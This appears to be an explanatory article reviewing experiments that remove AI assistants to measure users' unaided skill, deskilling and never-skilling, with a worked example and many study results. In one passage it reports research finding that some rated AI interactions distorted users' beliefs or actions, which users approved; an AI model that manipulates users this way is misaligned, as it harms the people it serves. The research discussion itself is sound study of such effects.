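# Withdrawal tests and long-term holdout groups for measuring what AI users can still do without AI

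## How an assistant can look more useful while its users lose ground

Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for work they once did alone, including writing text and code. Researchers can learn little from the finished work about how this affects the users themselves, so they have to look at what users can still do without the assistant. In a withdrawal test, an experimenter takes the AI away from people who have been using it and sets them a task. In a persistent holdout, a company or research team keeps a randomly chosen group without the product for months or years and compares them with users.

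As early as 1983, Bainbridge argued that automation lets manual and cognitive skills decay through disuse. Psychologists of learning have also long distinguished how well people perform during practice from what they retain afterwards. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) builds on both ideas.

### A worked example

An examiner scores a hypothetical worker's output out of 100. On the first day, the worker scores 60 alone and 80 with an AI assistant. After a year of regular use, the worker scores 50 alone and 82 with the assistant. A year of ordinary practice without AI would have raised the unaided score to 66.

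| | First day | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI (A) | 80 | 82 |
| Unaided performance (U) | 60 | 50 |
| Never-user path (N) | 60 | 66 |
| Session gain (A − U) | 20 | 32 |
| Net gain (A − N) | 20 | 16 |
| Baseline erosion (N − U) | 0 | 16 |

The session gain is performance with AI minus what the same person can do unaided at that moment. It rose from 20 to 32, so by this measure the assistant became 60% more useful. The net gain uses a different yardstick, the never-user path, which is how well the same person would now do unaided had they never used AI. By that measure the benefit fell from 20 to 16. Baseline erosion is the distance between the never-user path and current unaided performance. Adding and subtracting N links the three:

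A − U = (A − N) + (N − U)

session gain = net gain + baseline erosion

32 = 16 + 16

Half of what the assistant seems to contribute after a year only makes up for ground the worker has lost. Of the 12-point rise in session gain, 2 points come from better assisted work (80 to 82) and 10 from worse unassisted work (60 to 50).

Erosion can be negative because some people learn from an assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials with mixed results, including one with 211 students in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores. If the worker in the example had learned enough to reach 70 alone, erosion would be −4 and the session gain only 12, while the net gain would still be 16. Measured by session gain, an assistant that teaches well therefore looks less useful than one that teaches nothing.

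### Why session data cannot separate the two terms

Most of what a provider sees happens while users have the assistant switched on. Task success measures only A, which rose slightly in the example, from 80 to 82. Estimating time saved requires guessing how long the job would have taken without AI. If users base that guess on their current unaided speed, those who have slowed down will report larger savings. Ratings can be distorted in the same way, because users who would be stuck without the assistant have good reason to call it helpful. Fan points out that usage logs cover millions of conversations but don't measure what users can do independently, while the controlled studies that do measure it include about a thousand people at most.

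Users' self-assessments don't reliably show what they can do without AI. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people play the end of a game of Othello with a chat assistant and 100 play it without. Everyone then played two more endgames alone. In the first game, players with the assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without. In the games played alone, the difference was only a quarter of a disc, too small to distinguish from chance, yet the former AI users still rated their success higher (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale). Among them, those who had done better with the assistant tended to do worse without it. That correlation may reflect which people relied on the assistant rather than an effect of relying on it, but in either case a good assisted score was a poor guide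 to unassisted performance.

Users can also approve of interactions that lead to outcomes they would not endorse. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave those interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that users had actually acted against their own values, often with regret. The study did not measure skill, but it suggests that ratings can fail to reflect a harm until the user notices it.

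### What each design estimates

Splitting the session gain into net gain and erosion requires both U and N. A withdrawal test measures U, which is the worker's score of 50 when the assistant is removed after a year. It can't measure N, the score the worker would have had without using AI, because the worker did use it. A group randomly assigned not to use AI gives N, but only as an average across people. The net gain is the users' assisted score of 82 minus that group's score of 66, and the erosion is 66 minus the users' unaided score of 50.

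Four terms recur in such studies. Random assignment means chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group doesn't get the AI, so its results show what would have happened anyway. An effect size in standard deviations is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which lets readers compare studies that use different tests. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

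In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had just lost an AI assistant solved fewer fraction problems than the control group. The effect size was −0.20, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03. The whole interval is below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to moderate.

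A before-and-after test needs no control group, but it understates erosion because it misses growth that would otherwise have happened. The worker's score falls from 60 to 50, so the test shows a loss of 10 points. The erosion is 16 points, because the worker would have reached 66 without the assistant.

In an experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), this kind of loss would have looked like progress to a tester who saw only the participants offered cheap AI hints. The 124 adults in the study solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of buying hints from a simulated AI, then alone again. Those with cheap hints improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute between the two unaided rounds, while the group without AI improved by 1.95. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because the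 difference passes only a lenient statistical test and all groups were equally accurate at the end, though those who had had cheap hints took longer over each puzzle (112 seconds against 92).

People who are left alone also change in other ways. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a trial of 375 people who each held a misconception about psychology. A tailored AI conversation weakened the belief far more than a neutral AI chat did, but over two months that advantage shrank by 15.8 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the shrinkage was not due to forgetting, because 9.8 of the points came from the comparison group, whose belief faded although nobody had corrected it. Part of that fading may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme answers tend to be milder when people are asked again. If people who never used AI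 get worse over time, as they might at a skill the job no longer exercises, a before-and-after test will instead overstate the erosion caused by AI.

### Four reasons for a poor score after removal

If a worker loses the assistant on the first day, their score drops from 80 to 60 even though none of their skill has eroded. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the general point that a drop in performance on removal shows the tool was useful, and the person may be exactly as capable as before. An unaided score below that of comparable people who never used AI does need explaining. It has four possible causes, which call for different remedies.

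The worker may have lost a skill, which medical writers call deskilling, or never acquired it, which they call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines never-skilling as failing to develop a capability because AI displaces the mental work that would have formed it. In the example, the worker lost 10 of the 16 points and never acquired the other 6. Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling because, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) notes, earlier assessments had shown competence. Never-skilling is not confined to beginners, because even a doctor with decades of practice can meet a kind of case for which they have no well-formed mental pattern.

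Users can also learn an assistant's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment with 86 medical students, some of whom trained with a simulated AI that was reliable except on one class of difficult cases. When those students later worked alone, they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had gotten right, but they repeated its error on the kind it had gotten wrong. A single overall score would average these two effects.

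Disruption or low effort can lower a test score even when the skill is intact. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, the assistant disappeared without warning, pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem. Former AI users skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% in the control group, and some of them could perhaps have solved the problems they skipped. In the second experiment, the control group also had a side panel that disappeared before the test, so that both groups were disrupted. The gap in skipping narrowed to 10% against 7%, a difference within the range of chance. Reluctance to try is an artifact of the test if it wears off within the hour, but it counts as erosion if it becomes a habit, because it then reduces what people achieve without AI, just as forgetting would. Only a later retest can show whether it lasts.

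The last cause is the loss of other help. The worker who originally scored 60 may have relied on a colleague at the next desk, a search engine or a busy online forum. If the colleague has left and the forum has emptied because everyone now asks an AI, the worker will do worse even with every skill intact. Tappin gives a personal example in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, where the friend someone would have called is now busy with their own bot. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations that showed heavy reliance on Claude, and about a quarter of the patterns they found involved users whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Their data cannot show whether the isolation or the reliance came first.

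Laboratory tests tend to miss this cause because experimenters usually ask participants to work without outside help. A comparison with never-users can miss it too, because the forum has emptied for them as well. Their scores then drop along with the users' scores, and the gap between the two groups may hardly change.

### Whether the loss matters, and compared with what

People can lose many skills without being worse off. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not call someone disempowered for losing the ability to navigate by the stars when they have GPS. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues hold that unaided performance matters where a role still requires people to check, challenge or replace the AI, but they do not treat it as the better measure in general.

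The worked example supports this view up to a point. With the assistant, the worker scores 16 points higher than if they had never used it. If the assistant is available for a share *p* of working time, the worker averages *p*A + (1 − *p*)U. This exceeds N when *p* is greater than baseline erosion divided by session gain, which here is 16/32, or one half. If the assistant works 99 days in 100, the worker averages nearly 82, compared with 66 if they had never used it.

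That calculation treats all days alike, but the days without AI may matter most. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms that need their workers' skill because systems sometimes fail. Skill loss can also make it harder to give up AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models eroded skill as a switching cost that grows the longer people have used AI, so a user who dislikes a price rise is in a weaker position in the third year than in the first month. Skill loss could also lower A, since good assisted work may draw on skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives conditions under which more assistance lowers long-run skill so far that overall productivity falls, though this happens only if people forget quickly enough.

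A deeper disagreement is about N. Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect can only be defined relative to what the person would otherwise have done, and that the choice of alternative can change both the size and the sign of the result. In one experiment Tappin describes, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it.

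The example also depends on what the worker would have done without the assistant. The figure of 66 assumes that they would have spent the year practising. If they would instead have done other tasks and stayed at 60, the session gain is still 32, but erosion is 10 and the net gain is 22, higher than on the first day. The benefit of having the assistant has shrunk over the year if the never-user score is above 62, and grown if it is below. Nobody can observe that score for an individual user, so the argument depends on finding a credible comparison group.

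The right comparison group depends on the decision. A provider choosing between an assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints should compare users of the two. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that the alternative history used for comparison need not be free of AI. A school deciding whether to allow assistants at all should compare users with people who never use them. Even that comparison does not fully capture the effect on a whole society, because people who abstain from AI today still live among colleagues, friends and forums that AI has already changed.

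## Experiments that remove the assistant and test people without it

The simplest way to get a credible comparison group is to randomly assign some people to go without AI. Their performance is an estimate of how the AI users would have performed had they never used it, but only for as long as the experiment lasts.

### The standard design

In full, the design has six steps.

1. Everyone does a few tasks alone. This pretest shows whether the groups start level, and it lets researchers set aside people who can't do the task at all before an AI can hide the fact.
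2. Chance assigns each person to practise with the assistant or without it.
3. Both groups work through the same practice tasks.
4. The experimenter takes the assistant away.
5. Both groups take the same test without help.
6. Days or weeks later, both groups take another unaided test.

The difference between the groups during practice is the net gain, and the difference on the unaided test is the baseline erosion. The delayed retest shows how much of the erosion lasts. Most of the experiments below stop at the fifth step.

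### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and ran three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems and one used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and, for fractions, its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 12, 11 or 5 practice problems, depending on the experiment, the sidebar was removed and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

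| Unaided test | Former AI users | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment (305 people analysed) | | |
| Solved | 57% | 74% |
| Skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, of those attempted | 71% | 83% |
| Second fraction experiment (585 people) | | |
| Solved | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped | 10% | 7% |
| Solved, of those attempted | 79% | 83% |
| Reading experiment (168 people) | | |
| Solved | 76% | 89% |
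| Skipped | 8% | 1% |
| Solved, of those attempted | 83% | 90% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is the largest and the least trustworthy. The experiment had no pretest, so Liu and colleagues instead dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed people in the control group who were bad at fractions but kept people in the AI group who were just as bad, because the assistant had solved the practice problems for them. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

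By a rough calculation, if everyone excluded had scored zero on the test, the full control group would have averaged 54% and the full AI group 55%, eliminating the gap. If those excluded had solved one problem in five, the gap would be about 4 points.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to address this problem. Everyone now began with three easy fraction problems, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. The groups lost similar shares (11.7% of AI users and 12.9% of controls). The control group was also given a side panel that later disappeared, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. With both changes, the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap was not limited to the weakest participants. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the figures were 78% for AI users and 85% for controls.

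The groups still differed in their instructions, which encouraged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, and the AI group to use the AI. Some of the 6 points could come from that advice.

The reading experiment used the improved design, with one pretest question and a panel of test-taking tips that was taken away from the control group when the other group lost the assistant. The gap between the groups was 13 points, an effect size of −0.42 standard deviations, but the sample was small and the confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.73 to −0.11.

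Liu and colleagues scored skipped problems as wrong, so the solve rates combine giving up with answering incorrectly. Excluding skipped problems roughly separates the two. In the second fraction experiment, the former AI users solved 79% of the problems they attempted and the controls solved 83%, so about two thirds of the gap in solve rates was unrelated to skipping. If people tend to skip the problems they find hardest, this comparison overstates the ability of the group that skipped more.

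The controls had gained practice. They had just worked through a dozen similar problems, with the correct solution on screen after each mistake, and one of the three fraction problems in the test repeated a practice problem exactly. The AI users had seen the same problems, but many had not worked them out themselves. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so in the terms of the worked example, this is mostly skill never gained, with some loss of effort.

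At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. On the test, the answer-seekers solved 65% of the problems, while the hint-seekers solved 76%, about the same as the controls. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so Liu and colleagues warn that asking for answers may not have caused the lower score.

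The results for people who ignored the assistant show why the warning matters. They practised much as the controls did and had about the same pretest score (78% against 76%). If the pretest had captured everything relevant, they should have matched the controls on the test, but they solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the controls. Perhaps they were better at harder fractions or more willing to do the work themselves, which the pretest's three easy problems could not reveal. A similar hidden difference could separate people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

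### High-school mathematics

Online participants paid a flat fee have less reason to care about a fractions test than pupils working for a grade. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

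The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three groups. Control classes practised with their books and notes. The second group used GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 similar to ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Its prompt also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

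GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% below the controls, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the controls. The control average was low, at 32 marks out of 100, so the 17% gap is about 5 marks, or roughly 0.19 standard deviations.

GPT Base was also often wrong, giving the correct answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. Its mistakes might have misled the pupils, so the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues) compares problems on which it often erred with problems on which it rarely did. The errors sharply lowered practice scores but had only a small and uncertain effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that pupils suffered mainly because they used the tool as a crutch. GPT Tutor,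 unlike GPT Base, was accurate and held back answers, so the trial does not show which of these differences prevented the loss. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not improve exam scores.

Pupils with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### A programming library and a set of essays

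*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 experienced programmers who used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

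The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on the 27-point quiz, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. During the tasks, the typical control participant ran into three errors and the typical AI user only one. Shen and Tamkin think the controls learned more because they resolved those errors unaided. No participant knew Trio beforehand, so the whole gap reflects never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, rather than the loss of one.

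Shen and Tamkin also used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. The four people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own pattern, so the differences are best treated as hypotheses for a later experiment.

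In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The fourth session was a crossover, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that the ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions and poorer recall of their essays, and that neither measure fully recovered after the switch.

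The fourth session provides very weak evidence. Only 18 people took part, across both directions of the swap. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study as a whole would have needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the original paper contradicts itself on a key result. According to one passage, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, but according to the discussion, they did so less accurately.

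A more serious flaw is that the study had no comparison group that wrote unaided in all four sessions. In the fourth session, participants wrote on prompts they had seen before, but no group did so under the same conditions as earlier. The change in the former ChatGPT users therefore can't be compared with the change in people who never used it. Brain connectivity is also a poor substitute for a test of ability because, as Stanković and colleagues note, a lower reading could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

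### A trial in which AI access raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result in the 211-student trial cited earlier as an example of negative erosion. Undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The trial randomly assigned each student to a room where AI was allowed, with ChatGPT already open in a browser tab, or to one where it was forbidden. Two proctors watched each room. Everyone then answered five test questions without AI or any other source. About a week later, they returned to answer ten new questions and write a second essay, again unaided. Correct answers earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

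On the first test, students in the no-AI rooms got 56.3% right, and AI access added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. That is also 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the second, longer test varied less from student to student. If AI access had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as either one about 3% of the time.

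These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, but only 68% of the students who had permission used it. Contractor and Reyes estimate an immediate gain of 0.40 standard deviations for students who used AI because they were allowed to.

Graders who did not know which group a student was in also rated the AI group's second essays, written without AI, higher for style and for relevance to the question. When their ratings were averaged with an AI grader's, the differences were 0.30 and 0.26 standard deviations. Scores for accuracy, evidence and organisation were higher too, but by no more than chance could explain.

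About 5% of the control group cheated on the first test, and AI access raised that share by 12.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain a third of the AI group's immediate gain. It does not directly explain the gap on the second test, which used new questions a week later.

### Why the results disagree

The table leaves out the first fraction experiment because of its uneven exclusions. A negative number means former AI users did worse than the controls.

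| Experiment | What people practised | Test | Reward for correct test answers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Fraction problems | At once | None | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Reading questions | At once | None | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | Same session | Grades | −0.19 |
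| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics | Same session | Grades | About 0 |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming library | Same session | None (flat fee) | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | A new topic and an essay | Same session | Lottery tickets | +0.27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | A new topic and an essay | A week later | Lottery tickets | +0.27 |

Contractor and Reyes compare their estimate with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments. The pooled average is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and losses are not the usual result in this wider literature. Many of the gains come from systems designed to coach, while the losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

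The type of task partly explains these results. People learn fractions by working through problems, so an assistant that supplies the answers removes the practice that would have raised their test scores. The Middlebury trial tested facts and mechanisms, which students can learn directly from a good explanation of how CRISPR works. They could let the AI draft a paragraph and still absorb the content. This account fits the programmers less well, because nearly all of them asked the assistant for explanations and as a group they still fell behind. Explanations may help less when the skill includes diagnosing faults, which people seem to learn by running into them.

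The tools differed too. Liu and colleagues used an assistant that would give the answer in response to a one-word prompt, whereas the Middlebury students had to decide what to ask. The Turkish trial offers the best evidence that design matters, because it randomly assigned classes to GPT Base or GPT Tutor. But the harm to learning does not simply increase with how much an assistant reveals. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had 132 adults use logical clues to put six objects in order. A simulated AI, available only in the middle phase, would reveal the position of either one object or three. Help with three positions improved performance while it was available and left no average loss afterwards. Help with one position did not improve performance, and its users later did slightly worse than people without AI, although that difference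 was significant only under a lenient statistical test.

How many people use the assistant matters because it can't displace the practice of someone who doesn't use it. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group used the assistant mainly to get answers. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs with the help of a language model and classed 32% of the AI users as having the AI do the work for them. Only 68% of the students allowed to use the AI did so, so this group was about a fifth of all the students allowed to use it.

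Even so, those students showed no loss. They scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the controls on the first test and 0.19 higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. Students who used the AI to explain things scored 0.44 and then 0.29 higher than the controls. Contractor and Reyes say the two groups diverged once the AI was gone. The essays support this better than the test scores do. The first group's advantage on the essays disappeared, but on the later test the groups were too small to distinguish 0.19 from 0.29.

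How people used the time they saved may matter more. The Middlebury students were in a laboratory with little else to do, and AI access did not change how long they worked. They spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Prolific participants, by contrast, get the same fee however quickly they finish, and Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes caution that they measured learning with time held fixed, and that students who use AI to finish coursework faster may learn less in total. None of these trials varied time alone, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

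The timing of the test cannot by itself explain the disagreement, since Contractor and Reyes found a gain both on the day and a week later. The Othello players described earlier also went straight from assisted to unaided games without any detectable loss. Timing does affect how a loss should be interpreted. Seconds after the assistant is removed, the controls are warmed up, while the former AI users are not and may also be annoyed.

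### When the broken promise does the damage

An experiment with 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest comes close to isolating that reaction. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. One had no AI, one had ChatGPT throughout, and one expected ChatGPT but lost it to an IT fault that the experimenters had staged. This deception raises ethical problems of its own. All the students did timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks based on the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools.

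Students with working access did better on the quantitative tasks, and the three groups did equally well on the verbal ones. The students whose access failed wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected help. Lost practice can hardly explain this, because the experimenters had promised these students help but had not trained them on it. More likely, the students had planned to work with help and then had to work without it.

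The experimenters then offered everyone a chance to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that gave wrong ones. Students whose ChatGPT had failed were more willing than others to replace their own work with the model's errors. The results are preliminary and each group had only about two dozen members, but any surprise withdrawal could produce the same effect, which would inflate the estimate of erosion. Suppose the worker in the example scores 50 on the day the assistant is removed but would score 55 after a week to adjust. A test on the first day would measure 16 points of baseline erosion, and a test a week later would measure 11.

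### Telling disruption from lost ability

Four features of a trial help to separate the two, and each has a cost.

If participants know from the start when they will lose the assistant, a poor score afterwards is harder to blame on surprise. Liu and colleagues told participants that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In the Turkish school, every session followed the same timetable, so by the end of the first session, if not earlier, pupils knew to expect a closed-laptop exam. The GPT Base pupils still did worse, even with grades at stake. That makes the Turkish trial the strongest evidence here that some of the loss is real, although its effect is smaller than several others in the table.

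Warning participants that they will lose the assistant changes how they practise. Someone who expects to work alone in an hour may pay more attention now. A trial with a warning therefore shows how people perform when they can prepare, as they can for a school exam but not for a sudden outage.

A settling-in period gives people some unaided tasks after the assistant is removed and before the main test, so that they can adjust to working without it. Liu and colleagues had no such period, and their test had only three problems, so a participant who failed the first one while still adjusting would have lost a third of the score. But settling-in tasks also give people practice. If former AI users catch up over twenty problems, they may have only needed to adjust, or they may have relearned the skill. Scoring the settling-in tasks can help researchers tell which happened. Recovery within two or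 three problems suggests that people still had the skill, while slower improvement suggests that they had to relearn it.

Repeated tests help because the disruption of removing the assistant should fade, while a lost or missing skill should not come back without practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot, but unaided accuracy straight after the conversations fell by 15.3% between the start of the study and the fourth week. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

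Unaided accuracy at the start of each session, before the conversations, did not change significantly over the month. If the skill had decayed, accuracy should have fallen at the start of sessions as well as at the end. The pattern fits an effect within the session, such as fatigue or a growing habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict. But with 67 people and a handful of news items per test, the study could have missed a modest decline at the start. All participants also talked with the chatbot, so there is no evidence of how people who only took the tests would have done by the fourth week.

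Incentives encourage people to attempt problems they could solve but might not otherwise bother with. Liu and colleagues told participants that correct answers would not affect their pay. Participants could also finish sooner by skipping problems. Wu, Yao and colleagues paid for correct solutions, Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets, and the Turkish pupils earned marks. Among participants given these incentives, only the pupils with GPT Base showed a clear average loss. This suggests that low effort contributes to some of the gaps in other trials, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

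A researcher could find out whether the gap reflects ability or motivation by randomising the reward, so that half of each group earns money for every correct answer on the unaided test. If the gap closes among those who are paid, the lower-scoring group had the ability but lacked the motivation. Rewards also make cheating more tempting, so the test would need supervision of the kind Contractor and Reyes provided. A gap that money can close may still matter outside the laboratory, where people usually aren't paid extra to think a problem through.

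Liu and colleagues gave their control group a sidebar of worked examples and then removed it. This is a useful addition to all four. It interrupts both groups equally, but losing worked examples is less disappointing than losing an assistant that answers every question.

### From one session to years of use

These experiments ranged from 15 minutes to the essay study's four sessions over four months, and their results can't be multiplied to estimate the effect of years of daily use. In the second fraction experiment, one session with an assistant lowered performance by 0.20 standard deviations. If each working day did the same and the losses added up, 250 days would lower performance by 50 standard deviations, which is more than any test can measure. Either most of the loss fades before the next day or it levels off, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long it lasts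 or whether it accumulates.

The effect could grow with repeated use. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel slow and the assistant becomes more attractive the next time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students. In their "cognitive debt cycle", delegating work weakens the ability to do it alone, which leads to more delegating. The effect could also shrink as people notice the problem and adjust. A pupil who fails an exam may study for the next one without the assistant, and a programmer who can't explain their own code in a meeting may start reading it. A single session is too short to show either process.

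Short trials also provide almost no evidence about the loss of established skills, because skills decay through disuse over a longer period than a laboratory experiment can last. The programmers had never used Trio, the Middlebury students knew little about their topics, and the participants in the fraction experiments missed only a few minutes of practice. The worker in the example lost 10 points of skill that they once had, and none of these experiments tested anyone in that position.

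The control groups also include people who already use AI. More than 80% of students at Middlebury already used it when Contractor and Reyes ran their trial, and Shen and Tamkin recruited only programmers who had tried AI coding tools. Random assignment spread these habits evenly across the groups, so any effect that years of ordinary use had already had on participants' unaided ability changed both groups' scores equally and doesn't show up in the comparison. A trial could therefore find that one more hour of AI caused no erosion, even if the previous two years of use had changed participants' abilities a great deal.

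To measure that longer effect, researchers have to recruit people who already rely on an assistant and have a random half of them stop using it in daily life, for long enough that old habits and skills could return.

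## Experiments that pay regular users to stop

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a product and pay a randomly chosen group to give it up for days or weeks. The laboratory experiments took an assistant away for a few minutes, set everyone the same task and usually ruled out other help. People who give up an assistant in daily life still have their own work to do and can do it however they like, so researchers can see which other methods they go back to, such as asking a colleague or searching the web, and what they leave undone.

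### A method borrowed from research on Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, a design that later experiments followed. Those who quit spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They felt better, knew less about the news, and used Facebook less after the study ended.

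Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team repeated the exercise with about 35,000 people. They paid one group to quit for six weeks and the control group to quit for only the first of those weeks (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*). Having the control group quit briefly helps because people who are never asked to give anything up can tell that they are the controls, and they have less reason to finish the surveys. If both groups quit for a while, both see themselves as taking part in a study of quitting, and they are less likely to differ in how they answer or in how many drop out. However, the comparison measures only the effect of the extra five weeks.

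The team also tracked app use on some participants' phones. Quitting Facebook cut time on that app by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who quit Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The 2020 paper, which relied on self-reports, had found a larger shift to offline activities. Self-reports of how people spend the freed time are therefore unreliable, and studies of AI have so far had to rely on them.

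### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to AI assistants. Its 625 participants were Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day, and paid both groups at a rate of $40 a week. A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked recent conversations on each participant's ChatGPT account, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. It could miss the use of a rival assistant on a phone, but the researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI assistants when they weren't supposed to.

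About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome, as participants reported it | Two-week group compared with one-day group | How often by chance |
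|---|---|---|
| During the two weeks | | |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 3% |
| Social support | +0.10 | 2% |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 2% |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | 8% |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 58% |
| Two weeks after AI returned | | |
| Loneliness | −0.16 | 2% |
| Feeling competent | +0.18 | 0.4% |
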